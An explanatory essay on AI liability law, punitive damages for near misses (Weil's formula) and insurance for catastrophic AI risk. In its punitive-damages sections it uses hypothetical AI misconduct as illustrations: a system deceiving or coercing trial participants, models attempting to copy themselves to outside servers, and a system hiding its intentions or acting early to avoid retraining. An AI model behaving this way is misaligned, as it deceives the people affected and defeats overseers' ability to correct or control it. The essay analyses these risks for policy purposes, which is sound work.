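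A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This needs no insurer, and Shavell shows that it can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. But it excludes companies regardless of how dangerous or useful they are. A developer with $1 billion and expected harm of $20 million a year could easily pay a $20 million premium, but a $10 billion asset requirement would shut it out. The rule would also have to exclude any assets that companies can shield from victims' claims.

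Evans and Gilpatric favour asset requirements, which forbid a company to operate with assets below some level, because financial distress makes firms careless. Trout objects that such a rule brings a company closer to closure, which adds to the distress. A requirement would also not affect Alphabet, which already meets any plausible threshold.

Other remedies don't depend on the company's own money. Shavell suggests making parent companies or lenders liable, which would give them a reason to insist on safety if they can see what the company is doing. Criminal penalties can deter executives even when the company has few assets, as long as a prosecutor can prove the offence.

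Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), which Trout discusses, proposes that other developers pay what a bankrupt one cannot. If the developer with $4 billion caused $10 billion of harm, five competitors sharing the rest equally would owe $1.2 billion each. Victims would receive more compensation, but the failing developer's own financial incentive would not change. It could still lose only $4 billion, so the research programme would still save it only $32 million.

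The competitors, however, would each save $9.6 million a year if the programme went ahead, or $48 million in total. They could profitably contribute the missing $18 million, or press the developer to pay for the research. But each would prefer that the others paid, and all of them would need access to a rival's safety work to know whether the money was well spent. They might also need protection from competition law before they could coordinate, and they would need an organisation with the power to police its members. American reactor owners set up such an organisation only after the Three Mile Island accident.

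### Expecting a rescue

A developer may also take risks because it expects the government to step in. Trout calls this "charity hazard", and he thinks it is growing because administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to the economy and national security.

If the government compensates victims but lets the developer fail, the owners still lose everything they had invested, so their incentive is no weaker than in an ordinary bankruptcy. A rescue weakens the incentive when it saves the company itself. If the developer with $4 billion thought there was an even chance that the government would pay its damages and let it keep its assets, it would expect to lose only $2 billion in an accident. The research programme would then save it $16 million a year instead of $32 million. The government can also help a developer less visibly, through free emergency services, cheap loans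 or generous contracts after the accident.

How much developers count on such help is uncertain. Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that the companies responsible received little charity, although they relied on government emergency services. A disaster could also turn the public against the industry. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. A developer that expects a backlash has more to lose than its own assets, while one that expects a rescue has less. Compulsory insurance depends less on which expectation is right, because the developer pays the premium before any accident.

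## Whether punitive damages for near misses can stand in for extinction

A developer that caused human extinction would owe nothing, however much it could pay, because nobody would be left to sue it. Weil told AXRP that other harms are also uncompensable, meaning that no court could make the developer pay for them afterwards. These include disasters that would stop the courts from working and accidents that would cost more than the developer's assets and any insurance it could buy. The limit of available insurance is uncertain. Weil understood that policies stopped at around $10 billion, but he used $1 trillion in his paper. He would set a low threshold for uncompensable harm and let developers raise it by showing that they could buy more insurance. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, compensatory damages would deal with risks up to that size, and only larger ones would count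 as uncompensable.

Suppose a developer's systems have a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so research that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the public. If the developer has $4 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so the same research would save it only $20,000 a year.

### The usual multiplier

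Raising damages to make up for missed lawsuits is the standard economic remedy when companies escape paying for some of the harm they do. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. If an accident does harm H and the defendant has to pay with probability q, the total award should be

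H / q

Suppose a developer's AI agents do $1 million of harm in each of ten break-ins, but only one victim traces the attack to the developer. That victim should receive $1 million in compensation and $9 million in punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the harm from all ten. On this view, the award does not depend on how rich the developer is or how badly it behaved.

For extinction, q is zero. Dividing by zero gives no answer, and there would be no award to multiply anyway.

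A court could award damages for extinction only in a case about some other event, such as a near miss. A safeguard might prevent the near miss while leaving the risk of extinction unchanged. The ten break-ins did not raise this problem because they were alike, so a safeguard against the one that reached court would also have prevented the other nine.

### Weil's formula

Weil would make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, and instead of telling its supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries are limited, but the developer, which presumably thought the system would behave, could not have been sure that the failure would be small.

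In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each claimant should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uncompensable harm that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected when training or releasing the system. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the uncompensable risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

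Suppose the developer with the $100 million expected loss also has a 5% chance each year of a near miss that does $5 million of damage. CT is then $250,000. If the near miss happens, compensatory damages are $5 million, or 20 times CT. With only one kind of near miss, EP equals EA, so the punitive damages are 20 × $100 million, or $2 billion. A 5% chance of paying $2 billion costs the developer an expected $100 million a year, the same as the expected loss it imposes on everyone else. Research that halved the risk of disaster would now save it $50 million a year.

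The result depends on how the court measures CT. Weil defines it as expected harm, but he also suggests that a court could instead count the harm the system actually did, since the developer would probably withdraw it after a near miss. CT would then be $5 million and the award only $100 million. The developer would face that award one year in 20, so it would expect to pay $5 million a year for a $100 million risk. To make the developer pay for the whole risk, the court also has to estimate how likely the near miss was.

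### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion, compared with $1 billion for a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people.

If a release with that extinction risk had a 5% chance of ending in a near miss, the award would have to be $1.6 trillion, far more than most developers could pay. A developer with $100 billion could pay in full only if the extinction risk was below about one in 16 million. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, noted that many people put the chance of doom from AI development as a whole above 10%. If a single system carried even a 1% risk, any near miss would bankrupt its developer, and it would still do so if research cut the risk to 0.5%. The threat of damages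 could still persuade the company to wait. Weil said that a developer facing a one-in-a-million risk should hold the system back for six months if better interpretability tools were on the way.

Under a literal application of American law, the damages for extinction might be zero. When someone dies, the estate can sue for what the person suffered before death, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. In almost every state, nobody can sue for what the person's life was worth to that person. A quick, painless extinction would leave no medical bills and no bereaved relatives, so there would be no losses to sue for. Weil doubts that a court would apply the law so literally, but he wants legislatures to add the value of the victim's life to the victim to damages for death.

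### Suppressing the warning signs

A developer could also reduce its expected damages by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train its agents not to commit frauds that victims would notice, without changing whatever would lead them to seize control of a power grid if they could. Suppose this halves the yearly chance of a near miss to 2.5%. If the award stays at $2 billion, the developer saves an average of $50 million a year in punitive damages, but the catastrophe is just as likely and the public can expect half as many warnings.

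The table compares this with more useful fixes, in millions of dollars a year. It ignores the small compensatory damages.

| What the fix does | Reduction in expected catastrophic harm | Developer's saving if the award stays at $2 billion | Developer's saving if the court recalculates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves near misses only | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Halves catastrophic risk only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
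| Halves both | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last column assumes that the court applies Weil's formula correctly. If near misses became half as likely, CT would halve and the award would double to $4 billion, so the developer would gain nothing by suppressing them. But the court would have to judge from a single accident whether its chance had been 5% or 2.5%. And as Weil acknowledges, if the developer eliminated near misses, it would owe no punitive damages however dangerous its systems were.

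His other protection is the elasticity term. Suppose the developer has two kinds of near miss that do equal expected damage. Preventing a model's failed attempts to copy itself to outside servers would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, with an elasticity of 0.9. Preventing clumsy frauds would do little, with an elasticity of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the developer expects to pay $90 million a year for the escape attempts and $10 million for the frauds. Halving the escape attempts then saves it $45 million a year, and halving the frauds saves $5 million. Without the adjustment, halving either would save $25 million.

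This directs the developer's attention to the near misses that matter most, but it has no effect when there is only one kind of near miss, because EP and EA cancel out. The elasticity also depends on how the developer prevents the accident. If it gives the model better goals, escape attempts and catastrophes both become less likely. If it only penalises failed escapes in training, the model may learn to wait until it can succeed. A court would have to predict which remedy a developer would choose and estimate its effect on the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has ever observed. Experts might be able to rank accidents by how closely they resemble the feared catastrophe, but putting the elasticity at 0.9 or 0.1 would be little more than an informed guess.

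Developers could also avoid creating evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would overcome companies' reluctance to study their own models, because proof that they knew about a risk could still expose them to punitive damages. Liability can also favour releasing a model's weights, which is riskier than running the model on the developer's own servers. Server logs may link a model to a cyberattack, but if the weights have been released, victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Weil's punitive damages would strengthen these incentives, because an incident that did $5 million of damage would cost the developer $2.005 billion if it came to court. His formula counts risks the developer should have known about, which makes wilful ignorance less useful, but only if someone discovers that the developer's model caused the harm.

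### Catastrophes that come without warning

Weil told AXRP that his scheme needs a high probability that a given system will have a near miss before it causes a catastrophe, but doesn't need many near misses. Filan thought ten cases would still be better than one, because they would average out differences between juries.

There are reasons to expect some warnings. A system with a narrow aim may have no reason to avoid getting caught after achieving it, as in the clinical trial, where the aim is achieved once the trial is over. A more ambitious system may try to take control and fail. Weil also drew on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on why a system might act too early. Waiting for a better opportunity is also risky if the system expects its developer to retrain it and change its goals.

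Punitive damages for near misses don't work if a capable system hides its intentions and behaves well until it can do irreversible harm, because its developer never has a near miss to pay for. The scheme also becomes harder to run as near misses become less likely, because the awards have to be larger. If the expected uncompensable loss is $100 million a year and the chance of a near miss is 0.1%, the award would have to be $100 billion. Weil suggested that a slightly different version of the same system might still have near misses, which would give its developer some reason to be careful. But he accepted that other policies would have to deal with any danger that comes without warning.

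### What a jury would have to estimate

To estimate N, Weil would have evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. Suppose they thought there was a 10% chance that a model could help build a pandemic weapon, and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would if it could. The combined chance would be one in 100,000. Adding up the expected harm from every item on the list gives a minimum for N, because the evaluators may have missed something.

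Testing can't easily establish such small probabilities. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, evaluators need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 3 million. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way.

A near miss suggests that the system was more dangerous than anyone thought, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil's formula instead uses the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident, though the kind of failure may help to show what the developer knew or should have known. Weil expects experts on each side to propose different figures, with the jury choosing within the range a reasonable person could have reached. That range could be very wide. If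 extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, a one-in-10-million risk is worth $8 billion and a one-in-1,000 risk is worth $80 trillion.

He thinks rough estimates would be enough, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. Errors in both directions would then cancel out if juries were unbiased, but there is some evidence that they are biased. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), people eligible for jury service judged personal injury cases. They largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic and strongly affected by the size of the company. If real juries did the same, a large developer would pay more than a small one for creating the same risk.

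Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, 95% of them by juries. The jury awards were highly unpredictable and had no significant correlation with compensatory damages. Other researchers have found punitive awards in ordinary state trials to be highly predictable, but awards for near misses would be closer in size to those Hersch and Viscusi studied. Weil would not expect punitive awards to closely match compensatory damages, since a small injury can reveal a huge risk. The unpredictability is a bigger problem for him. The Constitution limits awards that are too high but does not raise those that are too low, so the errors would not cancel out.

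The economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed formula that could leave juries less to decide. Punitive damages would rise steeply with the number of warning signs on a checklist that an accident showed. Weil told AXRP that this formula seemed arbitrary. It gives every item the same weight, and many items are matters of degree, such as how far a system was improving itself. He was open to a legislature enacting a better formula if juries could easily estimate its terms, but he did not think anyone had one yet. Any such formula would also have to adjust for how likely the near miss was, or it would reward developers for suppressing near misses.

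### Who should receive the money

If the victims of the $5 million accident received $2 billion in punitive damages, they would get 400 times their loss on top of full compensation. The developer has the same incentive whoever receives the money, so a court could send most of it elsewhere. Weil would put part of it into an AI safety fund. Officials would then have to choose which research to support, a decision that liability is supposed to leave to developers.

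Eight states set a precedent for dividing awards, with laws that sent part of each punitive award to a public fund (Sharkey 2003, *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*). Sharkey argued that some punitive damages are really compensation for people the defendant harmed who are not in court. She proposed calling these "societal damages" and using them to pay those people or to repair wider harm.

Sharkey's theory explains why the claimant need not keep all the money, but it fits a near miss badly. Societal damages compensate for losses that have happened, and after a near miss the people an AI catastrophe might have killed are still alive. She mentions a separate category, closer to a criminal fine, that might apply to conduct that risks great harm to the public. She leaves it largely unexplored and notes that it raises different questions about whether courts or legislatures should set the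 amount.

Sending money to a fund could also encourage secret settlements. If the state took three-quarters of a $2 billion award, the victims would keep $500 million. Both they and the developer would do better to settle privately for $1 billion and call it compensation. The developer would pay half of what the formula requires, and the public might never learn about the near miss. A legislature could require a judge to approve such settlements, or give the fund a share of them.

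### What American courts allow now

Weil considers punitive damages the hardest part of his proposal to get from judges. Courts generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil described recklessness as conduct that even an ordinarily unreasonable person would avoid. Most developers whose systems have near misses would therefore not have to pay punitive damages, especially if they had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks some of them could be liable for punitive damages under existing law. He argues that a developer would risk punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then argued in its defense that it had no way to reduce the danger.

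Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, sees no economic justification for requiring malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. However it behaves, a company has too little reason to take care if it usually escapes liability, but needs no further deterrent if it always pays for the harm it causes. Courts also use punitive damages to express society's disapproval, though, and the requirement fits that purpose. Weil does not expect judges to adopt his view, noting that they have not adopted a similar one from Polinsky and Shavell, who are more prestigious than he is.

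The US Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Four of its decisions matter most here.

| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | Upheld |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | Struck down |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | Struck down |
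| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | Sent back to the state court |

*TXO* is the most helpful case for Weil. An oil and gas company tried to use a baseless legal claim to take another firm's royalties, and the other firm lost only what it spent on lawyers. The lead opinion also considered the harm the scheme would have done if it had worked. It gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars. Weil applies the same reasoning to near misses.

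*BMW v. Gore* concerned a repainted car sold as new. The Supreme Court told judges reviewing punitive damages to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the claimant, and what penalties the law sets for similar conduct. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented and called these guideposts a "road to nowhere", according to Shapiro's *Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages*.

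In *State Farm*, the Court made the comparison with harm much stricter, saying that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. It left room for exceptions, such as when an especially bad act does little economic damage. If a court allowed nine times the compensatory damages for the $5 million near miss, the punitive award would be $45 million instead of $2 billion. With a 5% chance of a near miss each year, the developer would expect to pay $2.25 million a year in punitive damages for its $100 million risk. Sharkey also points out that the Court rejected an argument based on how rarely State Farm would face punishment, which is the main reason economists give for multiplying damages.

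*Philip Morris*, brought by a smoker's widow, is the most serious obstacle. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case, though it may consider their injuries when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that any potential harm must be harm to the claimant. Almost all of the damages in Weil's formula are for risks to other people. A one-in-a-million extinction risk comes to $80 billion for all of humanity but only $10 for each person. *TXO* did not reduce the potential harm to reflect how unlikely it was, so a court might instead count the claimant's life at its full $10 million. Even then, nine times that would be $90 million.

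### What a statute could change

State legislatures can override judge-made law, so a state could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, for AI alone or for all cases. It could also tell juries how to calculate the award, change the damages for death and decide who receives the money. Weil thinks a statute might ease the constitutional problem, because the due process limits exist partly to give companies fair notice of what they may have to pay. But notice would not remove the rule against punishing harm to people outside the case, and no ordinary statute can overturn a constitutional ruling.

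A legislature could avoid some of the difficulty by using a civil penalty. A state attorney general would sue the developer for creating the risk, and the money would go to the public, so the claim would not depend on one victim standing in for everybody else. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the Supreme Court tests whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the offence and does not apply a single-digit ratio. A penalty that matched Weil's award in the example would be 400 times the ARCH Act's usual cap of $5 million per violation, and a court would still have to estimate the risk.

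Weil warned that legislatures usually change tort law to limit liability and almost never to make suing easier. He thought they would be more likely to expand liability if politicians became worried enough to consider banning or pausing AI development, because making companies pay for the risks they create would then look moderate.

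## Whether insurers can cover and price catastrophic AI risk

Weil would use punitive damages for harms too large for insurance to cover, so his scheme, like Trout's, depends on how much insurers can pay. Both schemes also need insurers to price the risk correctly and to keep developers from becoming less careful once insured.

### How much insurers could pay

The largest property and casualty policies, which cover damage and liability for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, pay up to a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, so Trout puts the limit for one company at about $20 billion. Insurers back these policies with their surplus, which is what they own beyond what they expect to owe. American property and casualty insurers had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, but it also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and factory fires, so only a small part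 of it could cover AI losses.

Insurers promise far more than they own. Trout roughly estimates that American insurers, which collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums, have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or about 27 to 41 times their surplus. The estimate assumes that cover typically costs 2% to 3% of the amount insured. Insurers can promise this much because their customers do not all suffer losses in the same year.

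AI losses may not be independent of one another. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, point out that if only a few companies develop frontier models, the failure of one model may affect many applications. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 100 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $50 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 1,900. If all 100 businesses use the same model, and a single flaw would hit all of them at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion for the year when the flaw appears.

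Setting that money aside is expensive. If the insurer's investors want a 10% yearly return on it, they need $5 million a year in the first case and $100 million in the second. Before administrative costs, the insurer would have to charge its customers a total of $15 million or $110 million for the same average harm.

Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The newspaper's October 2025 report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, said OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a sixth of the $2 billion minimum that Trout proposes. Weil and colleagues think an AI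 system controlling critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage if it failed.

Anthropic gave a similar warning when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It said its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It also said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what insurers would refuse to cover.

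Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers also reports that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit. A large accident could therefore cost Anthropic more than the damages it owed directly.

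The small amount of cover on sale does not show how much insurers could offer, because no law requires developers to buy it. Nuclear insurers could offer much more cover once they pooled their resources, but they were insuring separate reactors in separate places. An AI pool would have to hold more capital for each dollar of expected loss, because its losses would be more likely to occur together.

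### AI exclusions and specialist cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", and it usually helped their customers, because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in their favour. In 2025 Trout found that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from chatbot errors and copyright claims.

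Insurers have since begun to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, now offers clauses that exclude AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use three of these clauses. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The exclusions began to take effect in January 2026. AIG also asked for permission but said it had no plans to use it, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*.

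Erin Kenneally said in an interview for Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. Some businesses may not have noticed the change. The law firm Fenwick also warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that different kinds of policy may each exclude the same claim. If an AI agent deleted a client's records by mistake, for example, a general policy might exclude the loss because AI caused it, and a cyber policy might exclude it because nobody had attacked the system.

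These exclusions mainly affect ordinary accidents at businesses that use AI. Standard policies already left out most catastrophes, because they exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim is sued 50 times over one data breach, its insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

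An insurance exclusion for AI harms can make a business more careful, since the business must then pay for its own accidents. But a small business may not have the money, and no insurer will be checking how it uses AI.

New policies cover part of the gap. QBE, an Australian insurer, will pay fines under the EU's AI Act for customers that can show they follow the Act's governance rules. Another new product pays if, for example, a business publishes an AI-written brochure containing someone else's copyrighted material. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to insure companies' AI agents, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That money would cover 0.5% of a $2 billion accident if Harbor kept all of it for claims.

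In September 2026, Gregory Allen of CSIS described the insurers' retreat as "regulating by withdrawal", because businesses may avoid AI they cannot insure. He made four proposals:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run a database of AI incidents.
- The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, would set up a working group on AI.
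- Licensed private organisations would verify AI systems.
- The federal government would introduce a financial backstop in stages, modelled on nuclear insurance.

The database would help insurers set prices, and the verifiers could save each insurer from hiring its own experts on frontier models. The backstop would let insurers offer more coverage. But CSIS mainly wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. A backstop that made insurance cheap for every developer would serve that aim but give none of them a reason to make its models safer.

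### Setting a price without a loss history

A car insurer can estimate next year's claims from millions of past crashes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so an insurer has to imagine how one might happen and estimate the chance of each step. Trout calls this causal risk modelling and notes that nuclear insurers do it because there have been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate the risk from past records.

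Suppose an insurer's engineers think there is a 1-in-50 chance each year that a developer's agent escapes from a test. They put the chance that an escaped agent reaches the controls of a power grid at 1 in 20, and the chance that nobody stops it in time at 1 in 10. The combined chance is 1 in 10,000, so a $2 billion policy has expected claims of $200,000 a year. If another team agrees on the chance of escape but puts the other two at 1 in 4 and 1 in 2, the combined chance is 1 in 400. Expected claims are then $5 million a year, and the price is 25 times as high.

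Such a model is attractive partly because it links the premium to particular safeguards. A developer that halved the chance of an agent escaping would halve its expected claims. But the insurer would have to believe the evidence for the improvement, with no past catastrophes to check that evidence against.

The premium must also cover expenses, a return on the money the insurer sets aside and usually a surcharge for uncertainty. Trout thinks insurers probably add this surcharge to avoid the winner's curse. Suppose the true expected claims are $2 million, and three insurers estimate them at $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. Their estimates are right on average, but the insurer with the lowest estimate offers the lowest price, wins the customer and loses money. Adding a surcharge when a risk is hard to estimate protects the insurer from this mistake.

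The surcharge weakens the reward for safety, because a careful developer pays for the industry's general uncertainty along with everyone else. But it also raises the value of research that only measures risk. A reliable test for dangerous behaviour could lower a developer's premium even before anyone knew how to prevent that behaviour.

### Terrorism and cyberattacks

Trout looks at how insurers have handled new kinds of catastrophe and concludes that they do reasonably well with risks they know about but cannot measure, but fail badly with risks they have not considered.

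Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies without charging separately for it. The attacks cost them tens of billions of dollars, and many then excluded it from their policies. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and made the Treasury share the losses. Sartain (2025), speaking to Congress for the insurance broker Marsh, called the programme a model partnership between government and business.

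Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays losses worth up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, provided the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. For example, an insurer with $5 billion in such premiums and $11 billion in claims would pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the remaining $10 billion, for a total of $3 billion. The government would pay the other $8 billion. These terms apply only to the first $100 billion of losses across the industry each year.

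The government charges nothing upfront for this promise, but it can later recover some of the money through surcharges on policyholders. The Act therefore restored cover without anyone having to price the worst attacks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that Congress had designed the programme to reverse an exclusion, and that a backstop for cyberattacks would need a different design (FDD, 2026).

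Insurers are excluding AI risks in 2026, as they excluded terrorism in 2002. But the owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist plot, whereas an AI developer controls much of the risk its models create. Free government protection would therefore weaken incentives to reduce risk more in AI than it did in terrorism insurance.

One part of the terrorism programme might be useful for AI without this drawback. The Treasury invents attacks and asks insurers what each would cost them. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes two examples, a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms and a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port, and proposes a similar exercise for AI. This would help insurers find risks they had missed and see where one event would hit many customers. It would do little to help them estimate how likely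 each disaster is, which is the harder part of setting a price.

Cyber insurance is Trout's most encouraging example. He judges it mainly by the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unusually high claims. In 2017, the WannaCry computer attack caused about $60 million in insured losses, and the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion. Yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance fell to 32.4% that year, and premiums stayed stable for the next two years. Even among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only about one in twenty had a ratio above 100% between 2015 and 2017.

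This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the NotPetya losses fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, which would not have raised the loss ratio for cyber insurance. By Trout's own standard, a ratio of 32.4% also suggests that insurers were charging too much. And a low ratio in an ordinary year cannot show whether they charged enough for a disaster expected once in 250 years, because an insurer that charged nothing for such a disaster would look just as profitable until it happened.

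Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, an event cyber insurers had not considered, and notes that the ratios have since recovered. Kenneally instead blames insurers' mistakes in handling ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Semafor likewise reports that insurers took massive losses in the 2010s because they lacked historical data. Trout's explanation would support his view that insurers mainly fail with risks they have overlooked, while Kenneally's would mean that they also underpriced a risk they already knew about.

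AI could also make the old cyber data less useful. The chief executive of the insurer Arch warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could make cyber losses faster, larger and more likely to hit many customers at once, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market*.

### How a flat premium removes the incentive

Poor pricing can cost an insurer money, but it can also make developers less safe. The earlier $50 million research programme cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. The table shows the developer's yearly costs, in millions of dollars, if it could pay the full damages itself but buys $10 billion of cover from an insurer that charges only for expected claims.

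| Insurance | Without the programme | With the programme | Does the developer fund it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Flat premium | 100 | 150 | No |
| Premium falls by half the reduction in risk | 100 | 110 | No |
| Premium falls by three-quarters of the reduction in risk | 100 | 90 | Yes |

With a flat premium, the developer pays $100 million whether or not it does the research, so it drops the programme. Because of this moral hazard, the expected harm to the public is $100 million a year instead of $20 million. The insurer has no obvious sign of a problem, because its premium still matches its expected claims.

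The programme pays for itself if the premium falls by at least $50 million, or five-eighths of the true reduction in expected claims, so the insurer does not need to measure the improvement perfectly. But even that level of accuracy is hard to achieve when two teams of engineers could disagree about the same risk by a factor of 25.

Insurers often deal with moral hazard by making the customer pay the first part of any loss. If the developer had to pay the first $1 billion, the research programme would save it only $8 million a year. The developer would have to pay the first $6.25 billion for the programme to be worthwhile, and the policy would then cover little more than a third of the loss from the accident.

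An insurer could instead refuse to sell a policy unless the developer ran the programme, which would save the insurer $80 million a year in expected claims. But if a competitor offered the same policy without the condition, the developer would probably buy that one.

### Insurers as private regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers overcome these problems. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of a regulator's work. Insurers have to decide which safety measures are worthwhile and monitor whether customers take them. After an accident, they investigate the harm and who caused it, as a court would. Trout cites the pair's examples of insurers enforcing private safety codes and auditing their customers.

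The Institute for Law & AI explains why an insurer might try to prevent accidents for profit. Reducing accidents lets it lower premiums and attract more customers. Once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that record how a customer drives. Insurers have also promoted safety technologies, such as the airbag, and then lobbied the government to require them.

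Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites them for cases in which insurers charged too little to gain customers, failed to coordinate with one another or did not control moral hazard. Some insurers encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Safety advice is also a poor investment for an insurer if competitors can copy it, or if customers resent it and leave. An insurer may also be sued for giving bad advice.

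Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and they disagree mostly about when. They disagree less about mutual insurers. Trout argues that the usual obstacles would also disappear if the law made a few frontier developers insure against catastrophes. Insurers would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so no competitor could copy their advice, and developers could not avoid strict conditions by going uninsured.

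A monopoly insurer would deal with the commercial obstacles, but it would still face the technical problem of knowing which safeguards work. It could make a developer adopt almost any safeguard, so it would need that knowledge to choose the right ones. Trout acknowledges that nearly all of the relevant expertise is in the AI industry, and adds that a government agency would have the same difficulty.

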